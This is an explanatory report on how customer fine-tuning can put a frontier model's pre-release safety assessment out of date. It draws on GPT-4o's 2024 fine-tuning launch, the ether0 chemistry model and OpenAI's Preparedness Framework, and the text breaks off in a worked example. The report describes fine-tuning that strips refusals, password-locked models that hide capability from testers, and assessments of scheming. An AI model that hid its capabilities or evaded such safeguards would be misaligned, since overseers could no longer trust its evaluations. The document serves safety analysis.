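# Fine-tuning access as a reason to reassess a frontier AI model

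## How fine-tuning access can put a safety assessment out of date

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model on a smaller set of data or tasks. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Several companies that develop or host large language models sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples from its own work, the company runs the training, and the customer can then use a version that should handle that work better than the original.

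Before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, developers test whether it could help someone cause mass harm and whether their safeguards against misuse work. A customer who later fine-tunes the model gets a different model, and the earlier test results may not apply to it.

### What a pre-release assessment claims

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests its models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. Models that reach what OpenAI calls the High threshold need strong safeguards before deployment. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches this threshold if it can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

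Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. For a model over the threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

Together, the two reports support the claim that the model's capabilities stay below a certain level and its safeguards hold, provided that people access the model in the way the developer planned for. For example, OpenAI might argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and its refusals withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. Testers who try thousands of hostile prompts and fail have learned how well the refusals withstand prompts, but very little about how well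 they would withstand fine-tuning.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) pointed out that developers had built their safety measures for users who could only send prompts to a fixed model, and that those measures did not necessarily cover users who could change it. OpenAI now lists opening a model to fine-tuning among the changes that can make an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable".

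### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Suppose a drug company wants a model to help its chemists. It starts with the developer's released model, called the base model here, and each fine-tuning job produces a tuned model.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the customer supplies example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. For example, a prompt might contain a chemist's rough lab note and a request to turn it into a standard solubility record, paired with the record the chemist actually wrote. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like these. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Customers can also start a new job from a model they have already tuned, so each job can take the model further from the one the developer assessed.

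In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the model tries tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The customer therefore supplies prompts and whatever the grader needs to score the answers. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation calls for a prompt that ends with a user's message, plus extra fields for the grader. *Prepare data for open-weight models*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls for messages and a reference answer, and allows 100 to 20,000 examples.

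For the drug company, one RFT example could be a request for a one-step reaction that makes a given compound from chemicals on sale, with the compound repeated in a field for the grader. The grader looks up the proposed ingredients in suppliers' catalogues, predicts what the reaction would produce, and awards 1 if the product matches the compound and 0 otherwise. Nobody at the company has to know a good answer beforehand, which matters for safety because customers can use RFT to train a model towards solutions that their own staff could not have written down.

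### What ordinary chemistry training can do

The company's purposes are legitimate. Its chemists want to predict which compounds are toxic, so they can drop them early, and to plan how to make the promising ones. Both skills would also be useful to someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon. OpenAI says that the capabilities that lead to discoveries and cures can also lower the barriers to making and using biological or chemical weapons.

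A real project at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, looked much like the imagined one. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Mistral-Small-24B, a general model with 24 billion weights, on 640,730 chemistry problems. They began with some supervised training on worked examples, then relied mostly on reinforcement learning with automatic graders. More than 67,000 of the problems asked for a one-step synthesis. Several thousand multiple-choice questions dealt with chemical safety, and 342 with lethal doses.

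On every type of free-response task, the resulting model, ether0, beat the general-purpose and chemistry models that the team compared it with. It also beat human experts at designing molecules, though the experts could not look anything up. After 46,000 training examples, it predicted reaction products with 70% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for a specialised program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions. A tester would have seen little sign of this ability before the training. DeepSeek-R1, a strong general reasoning model of early 2025, succeeded less than 1% of the time on many of the tasks.

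The gains were uneven. On multiple-choice questions, which included those on toxicity, ether0 got 50.1% right, against 52.2% for OpenAI's o1. The project is also an imperfect stand-in for a customer's job on a hosted frontier model. FutureHouse held the weights and used 384 high-end chips for four days on the last stage of training alone. A typical customer would probably train far less, but from a far stronger starting point, and the ether0 results don't show how those differences balance out. Still, the project shows that a general model can gain a great deal of skill in chemistry from data that a drug company would have ordinary reasons to collect.

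### Three ways to undo the assessment

Customer fine-tuning can raise a model's skill in some domain, weaken its refusals, or change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Separating capability (what a model can do) from propensity (what it tends to do) helps show which part of an assessment each change affects. A model that can plan how to synthesise a poison but reliably declines to has the capability without the propensity.

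A gain in skill from fine-tuning makes the Capabilities Report less reliable. If the developer found that the base model fell below the High threshold, it may have released the model without the safeguards that the threshold requires. A customer who then fine-tunes it past the threshold has a High-capability model with weaker protection. If the base model was already above the threshold, the safeguards exist, but the developer tested them against a less skilled model.

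Fine-tuning can also remove abilities. Narayanan and colleagues report that the training that made ether0 good at chemistry also removed its general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. That loss matters somewhat for the threshold, which concerns help to novices. A novice whose experiment has failed needs to ask follow-up questions, and a model that can no longer converse answers them poorly.

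Fine-tuning can make the Safeguards Report less reliable by weakening the model's refusals. Even if the model has learned nothing new, it can then provide information it would previously have withheld. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* found that a customer can weaken refusals on purpose with a small number of harmful examples. The drug company could also do so by accident. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe fine-tuning as known to remove safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful, and they suspect that most well-intentioned developers don't know they are deploying a less safe model.

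In experiments at the National Research Council Canada, safety scores varied surprisingly when the team made seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so one reassuring test of a tuned model is weak evidence that the model is safe. Researchers were still measuring the loss of safety in late 2026. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines versions of two small open-weight models. Some were tuned for purposes such as coding and cybersecurity, and others were deliberately made unsafe. The models have between one and two billion weights, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

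A single fine-tuning job can have both effects. A drug company could end up with a model that is better at chemical synthesis and also refuses less often. Neither the developer's finding on capability nor its safety argument based on refusals would then hold for that model.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, which undermines claims about how it acts when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's framework allows a developer to argue, for instance, that a model consistently follows instructions or applies human values in unfamiliar settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes a study of models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but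 their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. If the drug company tuned a model to speak more kindly to patients, the model might also give worse advice, and repeating the capability tests could easily miss the change.

### Why one round of testing gives a lower bound

The original safety tests may already account for fine-tuning, depending on what access the developer expected to offer. Testers try to get the most out of a model through prompts, tools or training, which is known as elicitation. OpenAI's testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available software for letting it use tools and work in steps. They also match their elicitation to the access users will have. For example, OpenAI says this can include fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights.

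Success on a test proves that a model can do the task, but failure, even after thorough elicitation, may mean either that the model cannot do it or that the testers did not find the way to get it to. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have got the best out of a model. More fine-tuning might turn the failure into a success. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

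*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that testers try as hard as a motivated bad actor would. It acknowledges that there will always be another way to improve the model's score, so there is no clear place to stop. It would be more cautious to try harder than any attacker would, but the paper considers this probably a poor use of resources.

Testers also use fine-tuning to assess models, but the method has limits. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) examined them by training models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuning them without the password to measure how much of the hidden performance returned. This tests how well fine-tuning brings out skill the model already has. The paper cautions that this kind of elicitation does not help estimate the gains from very large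 fine-tuning runs that teach new capabilities. A drug company with years of private laboratory results could be planning such a run, and the developer's testers do not have the data to rehearse it.

Even if every result is only a lower bound, an assessment can still justify a release if it leaves room for later improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposes a safety buffer between the measured capability and the level that would cause concern. The paper adds that developers may need less of a buffer if they keep monitoring the model's dangerous capabilities and respond as these change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise allows for risk assessment both before and after deployment. Whether fine-tuning access calls for a reassessment depends largely on the size of the buffer. A model that tested just below a threshold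 gives far more reason to reassess than one that tested well below it.

### Hosted fine-tuning and released weights

How much a developer can do about a fine-tuned model depends on who holds the weights. In hosted fine-tuning, the training runs on the provider's servers and the customer never receives the weights. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the model and train it on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places hosted fine-tuning between downloadable weights and ordinary access, where customers can only send requests to a model.

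A host sees the training data, because the customer must upload it, and can monitor how people use the tuned model. It can refuse service at several points. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 on its cloud by invitation only. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* instructions mention automated screening of customers' data files. OpenAI runs safety checks on a tuned model once training ends and can block it from use.

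The host can also withdraw fine-tuned models and the ability to make new ones. OpenAI's customers lose their tuned models when the company retires the base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, among others. OpenAI is also winding down its self-serve fine-tuning altogether. It closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

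Developers keep almost none of this control once they release the weights. They do not see what data people train on, and a user who runs the model privately can leave out external filters and decline updates. Websites that host models can take a file down, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people have already stored. The developer's last chance to find out what fine-tuning could do is before release, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for extra testing at that stage.

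Some services fall between the two cases. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, which both have public weights, among the models that customers can tune on Amazon's servers. Amazon can refuse a job, but a customer with enough hardware and skill can download the same model and run the job elsewhere. A host's refusal is much more effective at preventing fine-tuning when the model is closed, because customers can't download the weights.

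Hosting gives the provider a chance to intervene, but only if it can tell that it should. In the drug company's case, the training file would hold solubility records, reaction problems and toxicity results. A program that searches the file for harmful content could pass every line, and the tuned model might still be much better at chemistry than the one the developer assessed.

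## GPT-4o in 2024: fine-tuning opened on a model already assessed

On 20 August 2024, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, its main model at the time. It had released the model three months earlier and published a full account of its safety tests on 8 August. Two customers reported on their tuned versions, and their reports can be compared with that account.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) announced the model on 13 May, with a risk scorecard dated 8 May. Outside testers kept testing successive versions until late June. The system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, followed on 8 August. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o* (2024) then announced that every developer on a paid plan could fine-tune the model. Customers started from a version labelled 6 August and paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) of training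 data. OpenAI said they could expect strong results from as little as a few dozen examples. A handful of partners had already been fine-tuning GPT-4o for about two months, so customised versions existed before the system card came out.

OpenAI had already begun offering fine-tuning in August 2023 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Within two months, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed that customers could use this service to undo the model's refusals.

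### Risk ratings and the use of fine-tuning in the tests

OpenAI was then using an earlier version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The worst of these ratings became the overall rating, and OpenAI would deploy a model only if its safeguards kept the risk at medium or below.

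OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other categories, so its overall rating is medium. The model did poorly on most of the tests behind the low ratings. Given ten attempts at each hacking-competition task, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help, it completed some steps but never succeeded. In the persuasion tests, its political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

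These ratings left a buffer, since a gain in hacking skill or autonomy would have had to raise a tuned model's rating past medium to high before the framework ruled out deployment. The card does not quantify this buffer, so outsiders cannot work out how large a gain would have brought the rating to high.

OpenAI used fine-tuning in its tests of GPT-4o. In May, it reported that it had tested versions with and without safety measures, "using custom fine-tuning and prompts" to draw out what the model could do. The August system card mentions "custom training where relevant" and gives one clear example, a biology test in which experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat. Some had help from the internet, some from GPT-4o, and some from a research-only version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse risky questions.

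The tests did involve fine-tuning, although most of the card's descriptions of individual tests don't mention it. The card also leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge how far the fine-tuning went. Apart from the biology example, OpenAI does not say which tests involved it. Nor does it give the amount of training data or say whether anyone tried to teach GPT-4o new skills, which the model would not have gained from being trained to stop refusing.

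Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning that it would game its overseers to reach a goal of its own. OpenAI notes that Apollo used basic agents, programs that let a model act in several steps, and made only a modest effort to draw out the model's abilities. This was probably enough for the released model, because its results were weak on tasks that required action. Apollo's finding offers less assurance about a version that a customer has trained specifically to work as an agent.

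OpenAI's *Model Card for GPT-4o* is more explicit about customers' fine-tuning. It is a shorter card for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. It is undated, but it draws on the August system card and so must be later. It places custom fine-tuning out of scope and acknowledges that people can use GPT-4o to unlock a wider range of abilities than the card covers. It refers readers to the public card for the full evaluation under the Preparedness Framework.

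The exclusion is consistent with the earlier statements, because OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-4o to find out what the model was capable of and still decline to describe the versions customers would make. A federal agency that tuned GPT-4o for its own work could not assume that the government card applied to the result. But the exclusion sets the scope of the government card, so it can't be taken as a description of what OpenAI tested in May or August.

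### What Cosine and Distyl achieved

OpenAI advertised the new service with the work of two partners. Cosine, a start-up, had used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to build Genie, an assistant that fixes bugs, adds features and reorganises code. Distyl, which builds AI systems for large companies, had fine-tuned GPT-4o to turn questions in ordinary language into database queries.

Cosine tested Genie on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then edits the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes tests it has not seen. OpenAI reported that Genie scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a new version of the benchmark. Genie scored 30.08% on the original version, where the previous record was 19.27%.

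Scores on the two versions are not comparable, because SWE-bench Verified leaves out many problems that were unfair or impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the original problems and flagged faults such as vague descriptions and tests that might reject correct solutions. As a result, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems checked, and the final set has 500.

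The same post reports that GPT-4o without customer tuning scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 16% on the original SWE-bench. Genie solved 219 of the 500 Verified problems, compared with 166 for untuned GPT-4o, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. On the original version the gap was about 14 points, or about 11 using the system card's 19% for GPT-4o. OpenAI obtained that score with the best public software and "best available post-training" at the time.

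Distyl scored 71.83% on BIRD, a benchmark with questions about 95 databases, where human performance is 92.96%. That put it first on the public leaderboard, just ahead of a system based on an IBM model, which scored 70.37%. In *The Death of Schema Linking?*, Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) describe training on only 500 of the 9,428 available examples. They tuned the model in rounds. After each round they tested it, asked it to reason about its failures, and used its answers to choose the next examples.

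### Separating the tuning from the surrounding software

Both companies put the tuned model inside software that gave it information and checked its output, and some of the improvement came from that software.

| Test | Model | Surrounding software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Untuned GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tuned GPT-4o (Genie) | Cosine's own | 43.8% |
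| Original SWE-bench | Untuned GPT-4o | Agentless | 16% |
| Original SWE-bench | Tuned GPT-4o (Genie) | Cosine's own | 30.08% |
| BIRD, development sample | Tuned GPT-4o (Distyl) | None | 59.18% |
| BIRD, development sample | Tuned GPT-4o (Distyl) | Distyl's own | 67.35% |
| BIRD, leaderboard | Tuned GPT-4o (Distyl) | Distyl's own | 71.83% |

OpenAI used Agentless, the best of the open-source programs it tried, to get its untuned scores. Genie used its own loop, which Cosine's *Technical Report* divides into planning, finding the relevant code, writing code and running it. Isolating the effect of tuning would require a score for untuned GPT-4o in Genie's loop. Without one, the 10.6-point gap could overstate the effect if Genie's loop is better than Agentless, or understate it if the loop is worse. The base models also differed. OpenAI's untuned scores came from the May version of GPT-4o,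 while Cosine, according to The Decoder, trained a variant that was not public.

Software of this kind can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI points out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the problems, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the program around it. That range is more than twice the gap between Genie and untuned GPT-4o on the Verified set. The baseline in Cosine's *Introducing Genie, an AI software engineering model* is GPT-4, which solved 1.31% of the original benchmark on its own and 12–15% in an agent loop. The jump from 1.31% to Genie's 30% involved a newer model and different software as well as fine-tuning, so it would be wrong to credit it all to fine-tuning.

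Cosine's description of the training gives some reason to think that tuning mattered. The first version of Genie handled its own mistakes badly because nearly all of its training data was finished, working code. Cosine then had Genie attempt the training tasks. When an attempt failed, the company used the known solution to create an example of how to correct it. Cosine says Genie's first attempts improved each time the company repeated this process, but it did not publish scores for each round, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

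Distyl's results allow a cleaner measurement of what its software added. On a sample of BIRD's development questions, the tuned model scored 59.18% alone and 67.35% with all of the software, a gain of 8.17 points. The software put extra information in the prompt, took a vote between several attempts, and corrected the output repeatedly. Maamari and colleagues plotted untuned GPT-4o but printed no score for it, so there is no corresponding figure for tuning.

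The closest substitute is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Distyl had not tuned. It scored 57.82% alone, 1.36 points behind the tuned GPT-4o. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 147 questions, which would make that lead two questions. With the full software, the lead grew to 6.81 points, or ten questions. The team had also used development questions to guide its choice of training examples, so the tuned model may have had an advantage on those questions.

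The growing lead suggests that tuning and the software around the model can reinforce each other, though it could also reflect other differences between GPT-4o and Gemini. If they do reinforce each other, a developer that tests a tuned model without that software may underestimate what a customer can do with it.

### How far the results apply to other customers

Genie is better evidence of what a well-supported partner could achieve with fine-tuning than of what the average customer could do in August 2024. Cosine trained Genie on billions of tokens, and Latent Space's *Is finetuning GPT4o worth it?*, a podcast interview with Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, describes it as the largest outside use of GPT-4o fine-tuning up to then. OpenAI also worked with Cosine on the size of Genie's adapter, a set of additional weights that the training adjusts.

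Others could have afforded the training, since a billion tokens would cost $25,000 at the launch price. Preparing the data was probably harder. Cosine had spent a long time turning the work of real software engineers into step-by-step examples, and had added errors to working code so that the model could learn to fix them.

Pullen's account also suggests that experience with an older model is a poor guide to what customers can do with a newer one. Cosine first tried its method on GPT-3.5, which could not take in enough code at once and was not capable enough for software engineering. The experiment convinced the company that its approach worked, but the resulting model was not useful. Cosine then developed Genie as OpenAI gave it access to GPT-4 and later GPT-4 Turbo. Someone who had assessed the tuned GPT-3.5 would have seen little to worry about, even though Cosine already had much of the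 method it needed.

### What the results meant for the autonomy rating

OpenAI also used SWE-bench in its assessments of dangerous capabilities, to help decide whether a model had reached medium risk for autonomy. GPT-4o's score of 19% appears in the system card under that heading. Four days after the card came out, Cosine announced a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o that scored 30.08%.

The training also addressed a weakness that had shown up in the risk assessment. OpenAI found that GPT-4o often spent a lot of time on trial and error over simple mistakes in the autonomy tests, and often failed to change strategy in the hacking tests when its first idea didn't work. Cosine had trained Genie to recover from its mistakes in code. Nobody has published a result for Genie on the hacking or autonomy tasks, so it is unclear whether the skill would have carried over. Cosine reported that Genie's reasoning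 and planning generalised well outside software engineering, and the company committed to careful red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), but its report gives no measurements of either. MIT's AI Agent Index lists Genie's safety policies as unknown.

None of this makes it likely that Genie was dangerous. Fewer than a tenth of the Verified problems would take an experienced developer more than an hour, and Genie failed more than half of the full set. OpenAI also warned that SWE-bench covers only a narrow part of what medium autonomy means, and even a medium rating would have allowed the company to go ahead. The results are evidence that fine-tuning by customers could make part of a system card out of date, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI should have kept fine-tuning closed.

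SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from public code, which a model may have seen in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. Contamination matters less when comparing two versions of GPT-4o from the same summer than when comparing models years apart, but it could still have favoured Genie if Cosine's training data overlapped with the test.

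### The promise of continuous safety evaluations

The launch post was brief on the safety of customers' models. OpenAI wrote that it had layered protections against misuse, such as monitoring how customers used their tuned models and committing to "continuously run automated safety evals on fine-tuned models".

This committed OpenAI to testing the fine-tuned models themselves rather than relying on the base model's results. The word "continuously" also implies more than a single test when training ends.

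The post leaves out most of the details a customer or outside researcher would need to judge the promise. It does not specify which behaviours the evaluations cover, what score counts as failing, what happens if a model fails, or whether a customer could use a tuned model before its first evaluation. OpenAI's later customer guides fill in some of this. Evaluations that check whether a model still refuses harmful requests could miss other changes, such as the broad misbehaviour that researchers later found in GPT-4o after training it to write insecure code.

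The largest omission is capability, which refusal tests do not measure. "Safety evals" might include tests of skill in biology or hacking, but the post mentions them alongside misuse and usage policies, which suggests a focus on what customers do with a model and how it responds. Tests like the biology study, which used expert and novice volunteers, would be hard to automate for each customer's model. OpenAI could more easily have tested a few heavily fine-tuned versions before launch to estimate how capable customers might make the model.

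The launch post reports no such assessment and does not mention the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have done one without describing it there, or it may have decided that the original tests were enough, since they had included some fine-tuning and mostly produced low ratings. That argument would have been reasonable in August 2024, and more convincing if the system card had stated how much fine-tuning the testers did.

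A week before the launch, OpenAI said its framework called for evaluations as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", even after training, and gave the example of connecting a model to outside software. Genie combined outside software with further training, and on one of the framework's own tests it scored more than 50% higher than the figure in the system card. OpenAI's framework did not name fine-tuning access itself as a possible reason to redo an assessment until 2025.

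## Written rules on when fine-tuning access requires a new assessment

Nearly eight months after opening GPT-4o to fine-tuning, OpenAI adopted a written rule that lists fine-tuning access as a change that can prompt a new assessment of an existing model. The rule is in section 3.2 of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. It leaves much to OpenAI's judgment, and two other passages in the document make its effect harder to predict.

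### When an existing model needs a new assessment

OpenAI starts with a general test. A new or changed deployment falls under the framework if it has "a plausible chance" of crossing one of the thresholds and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks that would follow. OpenAI gives four examples:

- frontier models that it plans to release
- agents that substantially advance what AI can do
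- updated models, or distilled ones (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), that turn out unexpectedly capable
- significant changes in how it deploys an existing model.

OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning as a change in deployment, along with releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Such a change brings the model back into scope only if it makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". Someone at OpenAI therefore has to compare the new access with the existing reports and decide whether either report no longer applies.

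This condition makes sense because it avoids unnecessary tests. A company might let ten partners adjust the tone of a model that scored far below every threshold, and a full round of tests would take up staff time and reveal almost nothing. An automatic rule would also make the company repeat work when testers had already fine-tuned the model thoroughly before release. If the conditional rule had existed in August 2024, OpenAI could probably have opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning without new tests, since most of the model's ratings were low.

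Staff have to guess the result of the assessment before deciding whether to do it. Whether a Capabilities Report still applies depends on how much customers could improve the model, and the best way to find out is to fine-tune the model and test it. Staff who expect a small gain have no reason to run that test, even though it might prove them wrong. FutureHouse's chemistry model, ether0, gained skills in training that tests of a general model without that training would hardly have revealed.

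The general test would require reassessment in more cases than the fine-tuning example. It requires only a "plausible chance", and a model that narrowly missed a threshold might meet that standard as soon as customers can fine-tune it. Since OpenAI uses the example to illustrate the general test, a cautious reader could treat the general test as the actual rule. OpenAI does not say which wording takes priority if the two conflict.

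### The two reports and who decides

The Capabilities Report is OpenAI's new name for the scorecard it published for GPT-4o, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It contains the results of automated tests that stand in for dangerous abilities, which are hard to measure directly. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, which is a score that suggests the model may have become dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. The score is not conclusive, because OpenAI also considers how reliable the test was and can order what it calls a deep dive, such as a study in which people carry out real laboratory work.

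For the Safeguards Report, OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments, so most new deployments should need few new ones. This is reasonable for a filter that runs outside the model, because a customer's fine-tuning does not change it. It is less reasonable for trained refusals, which depend on the weights that fine-tuning changes. Opening fine-tuning access could therefore make a Safeguards Report's account of refusals useless, even if its account of external filters still holds.

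It is also hard to say when a Safeguards Report stops being adequate if nobody has specified how strong the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, found the new version better organised than the old one but objected that its safeguards sections generally don't state the level of assurance required. The commentary concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

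In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, decides whether the framework covers a deployment. The group also reviews both reports and recommends whether to deploy. Its chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the members to one-year terms, makes the final decision on deployment and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

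OpenAI commits to recording the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It also commits to publishing its findings for major deployments. It does not commit to announcing when it has considered opening a model to fine-tuning and found a new assessment unnecessary, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI carefully decided against one or nobody raised the question.

### The exemption for models below the High threshold

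A footnote to section 3.2 seems to weaken the clause on fine-tuning access. OpenAI writes there that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one that did not cross a High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (To quantise a model is to store its weights less precisely so that it is cheaper to run.) Fine-tuning access can therefore still be a reason to reassess a model below the High threshold, but not ordinarily a reason to add safety measures.

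Part of the conflict comes from loose wording. The footnote is about models that "we" fine-tune, and OpenAI attaches it to the example about updates and distilled models, so on a strict reading it does not cover fine-tuning by customers. But OpenAI runs the training in hosted fine-tuning, and the footnote's reasoning would apply equally to a customer's version.

The footnote is also about extra safety measures, which are separate from tests. OpenAI could assess the model once when it opens fine-tuning, then rely on the footnote for the thousands of tuned models that follow. That is probably the most sensible way to reconcile the two passages, though OpenAI does not say this explicitly.

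The best argument for the exemption is that most fine-tuning is minor. Customers often want a particular format or tone, and a full assessment of every tuned model would be unworkable. Distilling or quantising a model usually reduces its ability, so if the original is below the threshold, the new version is likely to be too. OpenAI can also still act when it has evidence of a large gain in ability.

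But the exemption applies equally to a model that narrowly missed the High threshold and one that was nowhere near it. It also depends on OpenAI finding out about large gains. Cosine published Genie's scores to advertise the product, whereas a drug company would have good commercial reasons to keep its results private. If OpenAI only checks whether tuned models still refuse harmful requests, it may never find reason to believe that one has become much more capable. A model below the threshold may also lack the strong safeguards that would limit the damage if the presumption were wrong.

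The exemption applies to fewer leading models than it did in 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold for cybersecurity, so a tuned version could not rely on the footnote in that area. It is less clear whether the exemption would still apply in biology to a model that is above the threshold for cybersecurity but below it for biology, because the footnote refers to "a High capability threshold" and does not specify whether OpenAI applies the exemption to each area separately.

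### Whether testers must fine-tune a hosted model

The principle that testers should match their elicitation to users' access comes from section 3.1. OpenAI's only example there is fine-tuning a model whose weights it will release, as it later did with its gpt-oss models. The section does not mention hosted fine-tuning.

Testers work with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so they already account for customers who fine-tune the refusals away, but they may miss the effects of fine-tuning that gives the model new skills.

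OpenAI has some reason to treat hosted fine-tuning differently. A host can limit or stop a customer's training, whereas someone with the weights can keep training for as long as they can pay for it. A test that assumed unlimited training would therefore overstate what a hosted customer could do. The High threshold for biology also concerns help to novices, many of whom would struggle to build a good training set.

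These arguments support a lighter test for hosted models, but they don't justify leaving fine-tuning out of it. A skilled customer can do the difficult part of fine-tuning and give novices access to the resulting model. Some of the host's controls also work only if the host can recognise a dangerous job, which is hard when the training data is ordinary chemistry. Trial fine-tuning before launch would show how much the host relies on those controls.

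If OpenAI reassessed a model because customers could now fine-tune it, but tested only the base model, it would run much the same tests on the same weights. The scores would hardly change, and the new Capabilities Report would be no more informative about tuned models than the old one.

Hosted fine-tuning may still fall under the general principle in section 3.1, since OpenAI presents released weights only as an example of matching tests to access. Applying that principle would mean fine-tuning the model as part of testing before a fine-tuning service opens, but the framework never explicitly requires this, and a tester short of time could cite that as a reason to skip it.

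### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI's original rules were firmer on this point. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing the "worst known case" in each area of risk. Testers would evaluate base models with carefully written prompts, and also versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. For cybersecurity, this would mean training a model to hack and then measuring how good it had become. The commitment did not depend on how OpenAI planned to release the model. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, also describes it as a commitment to fine-tune for dangerous capabilities before testing for them.

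OpenAI promised to repeat the tests as often as needed, such as when a model's effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements that make training more efficient. Few customers' fine-tuning jobs would come near to doubling it, because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into the base model. The beta did not list fine-tuning access as a trigger, but such a trigger was less necessary because testers who had already trained the model for misuse would have a fair idea of what customers could do with it.

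Version 2 added the trigger and dropped the general promise to test fine-tuned versions. In the change log, OpenAI presents its new wording on elicitation as "more detail" and says it will "consider a range of techniques". A developer could fine-tune the model heavily before release or test it again when customers gain the ability to fine-tune it, and either approach could work. But neither check happens if testers did no heavy fine-tuning before release and OpenAI later decides that the old report still applies.

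It is unclear how fully OpenAI kept the 2023 promise. GPT-4o's system card came out while the beta was in force, and it describes very little of the fine-tuning that testers did.

### A worked example: a model just below the threshold

Suppose a company that follows version 2 sets the indicative threshold at 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and its model scores 56% (both figures are invented). The testers used a variant of the model that never refused, but they did not train it in biology. The Safety Advisory Group finds the model below the High threshold, and the company releases it without the safeguards that High would require. Six months later, the company wants to let customers fine-tune the model, using either example answers or graders.

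Staff first ask whether offering fine-tuning access is a significant change in deployment. Fine-tuning is named in the framework, so it probably is, although the head of a small pilot with trusted partners might argue otherwise.

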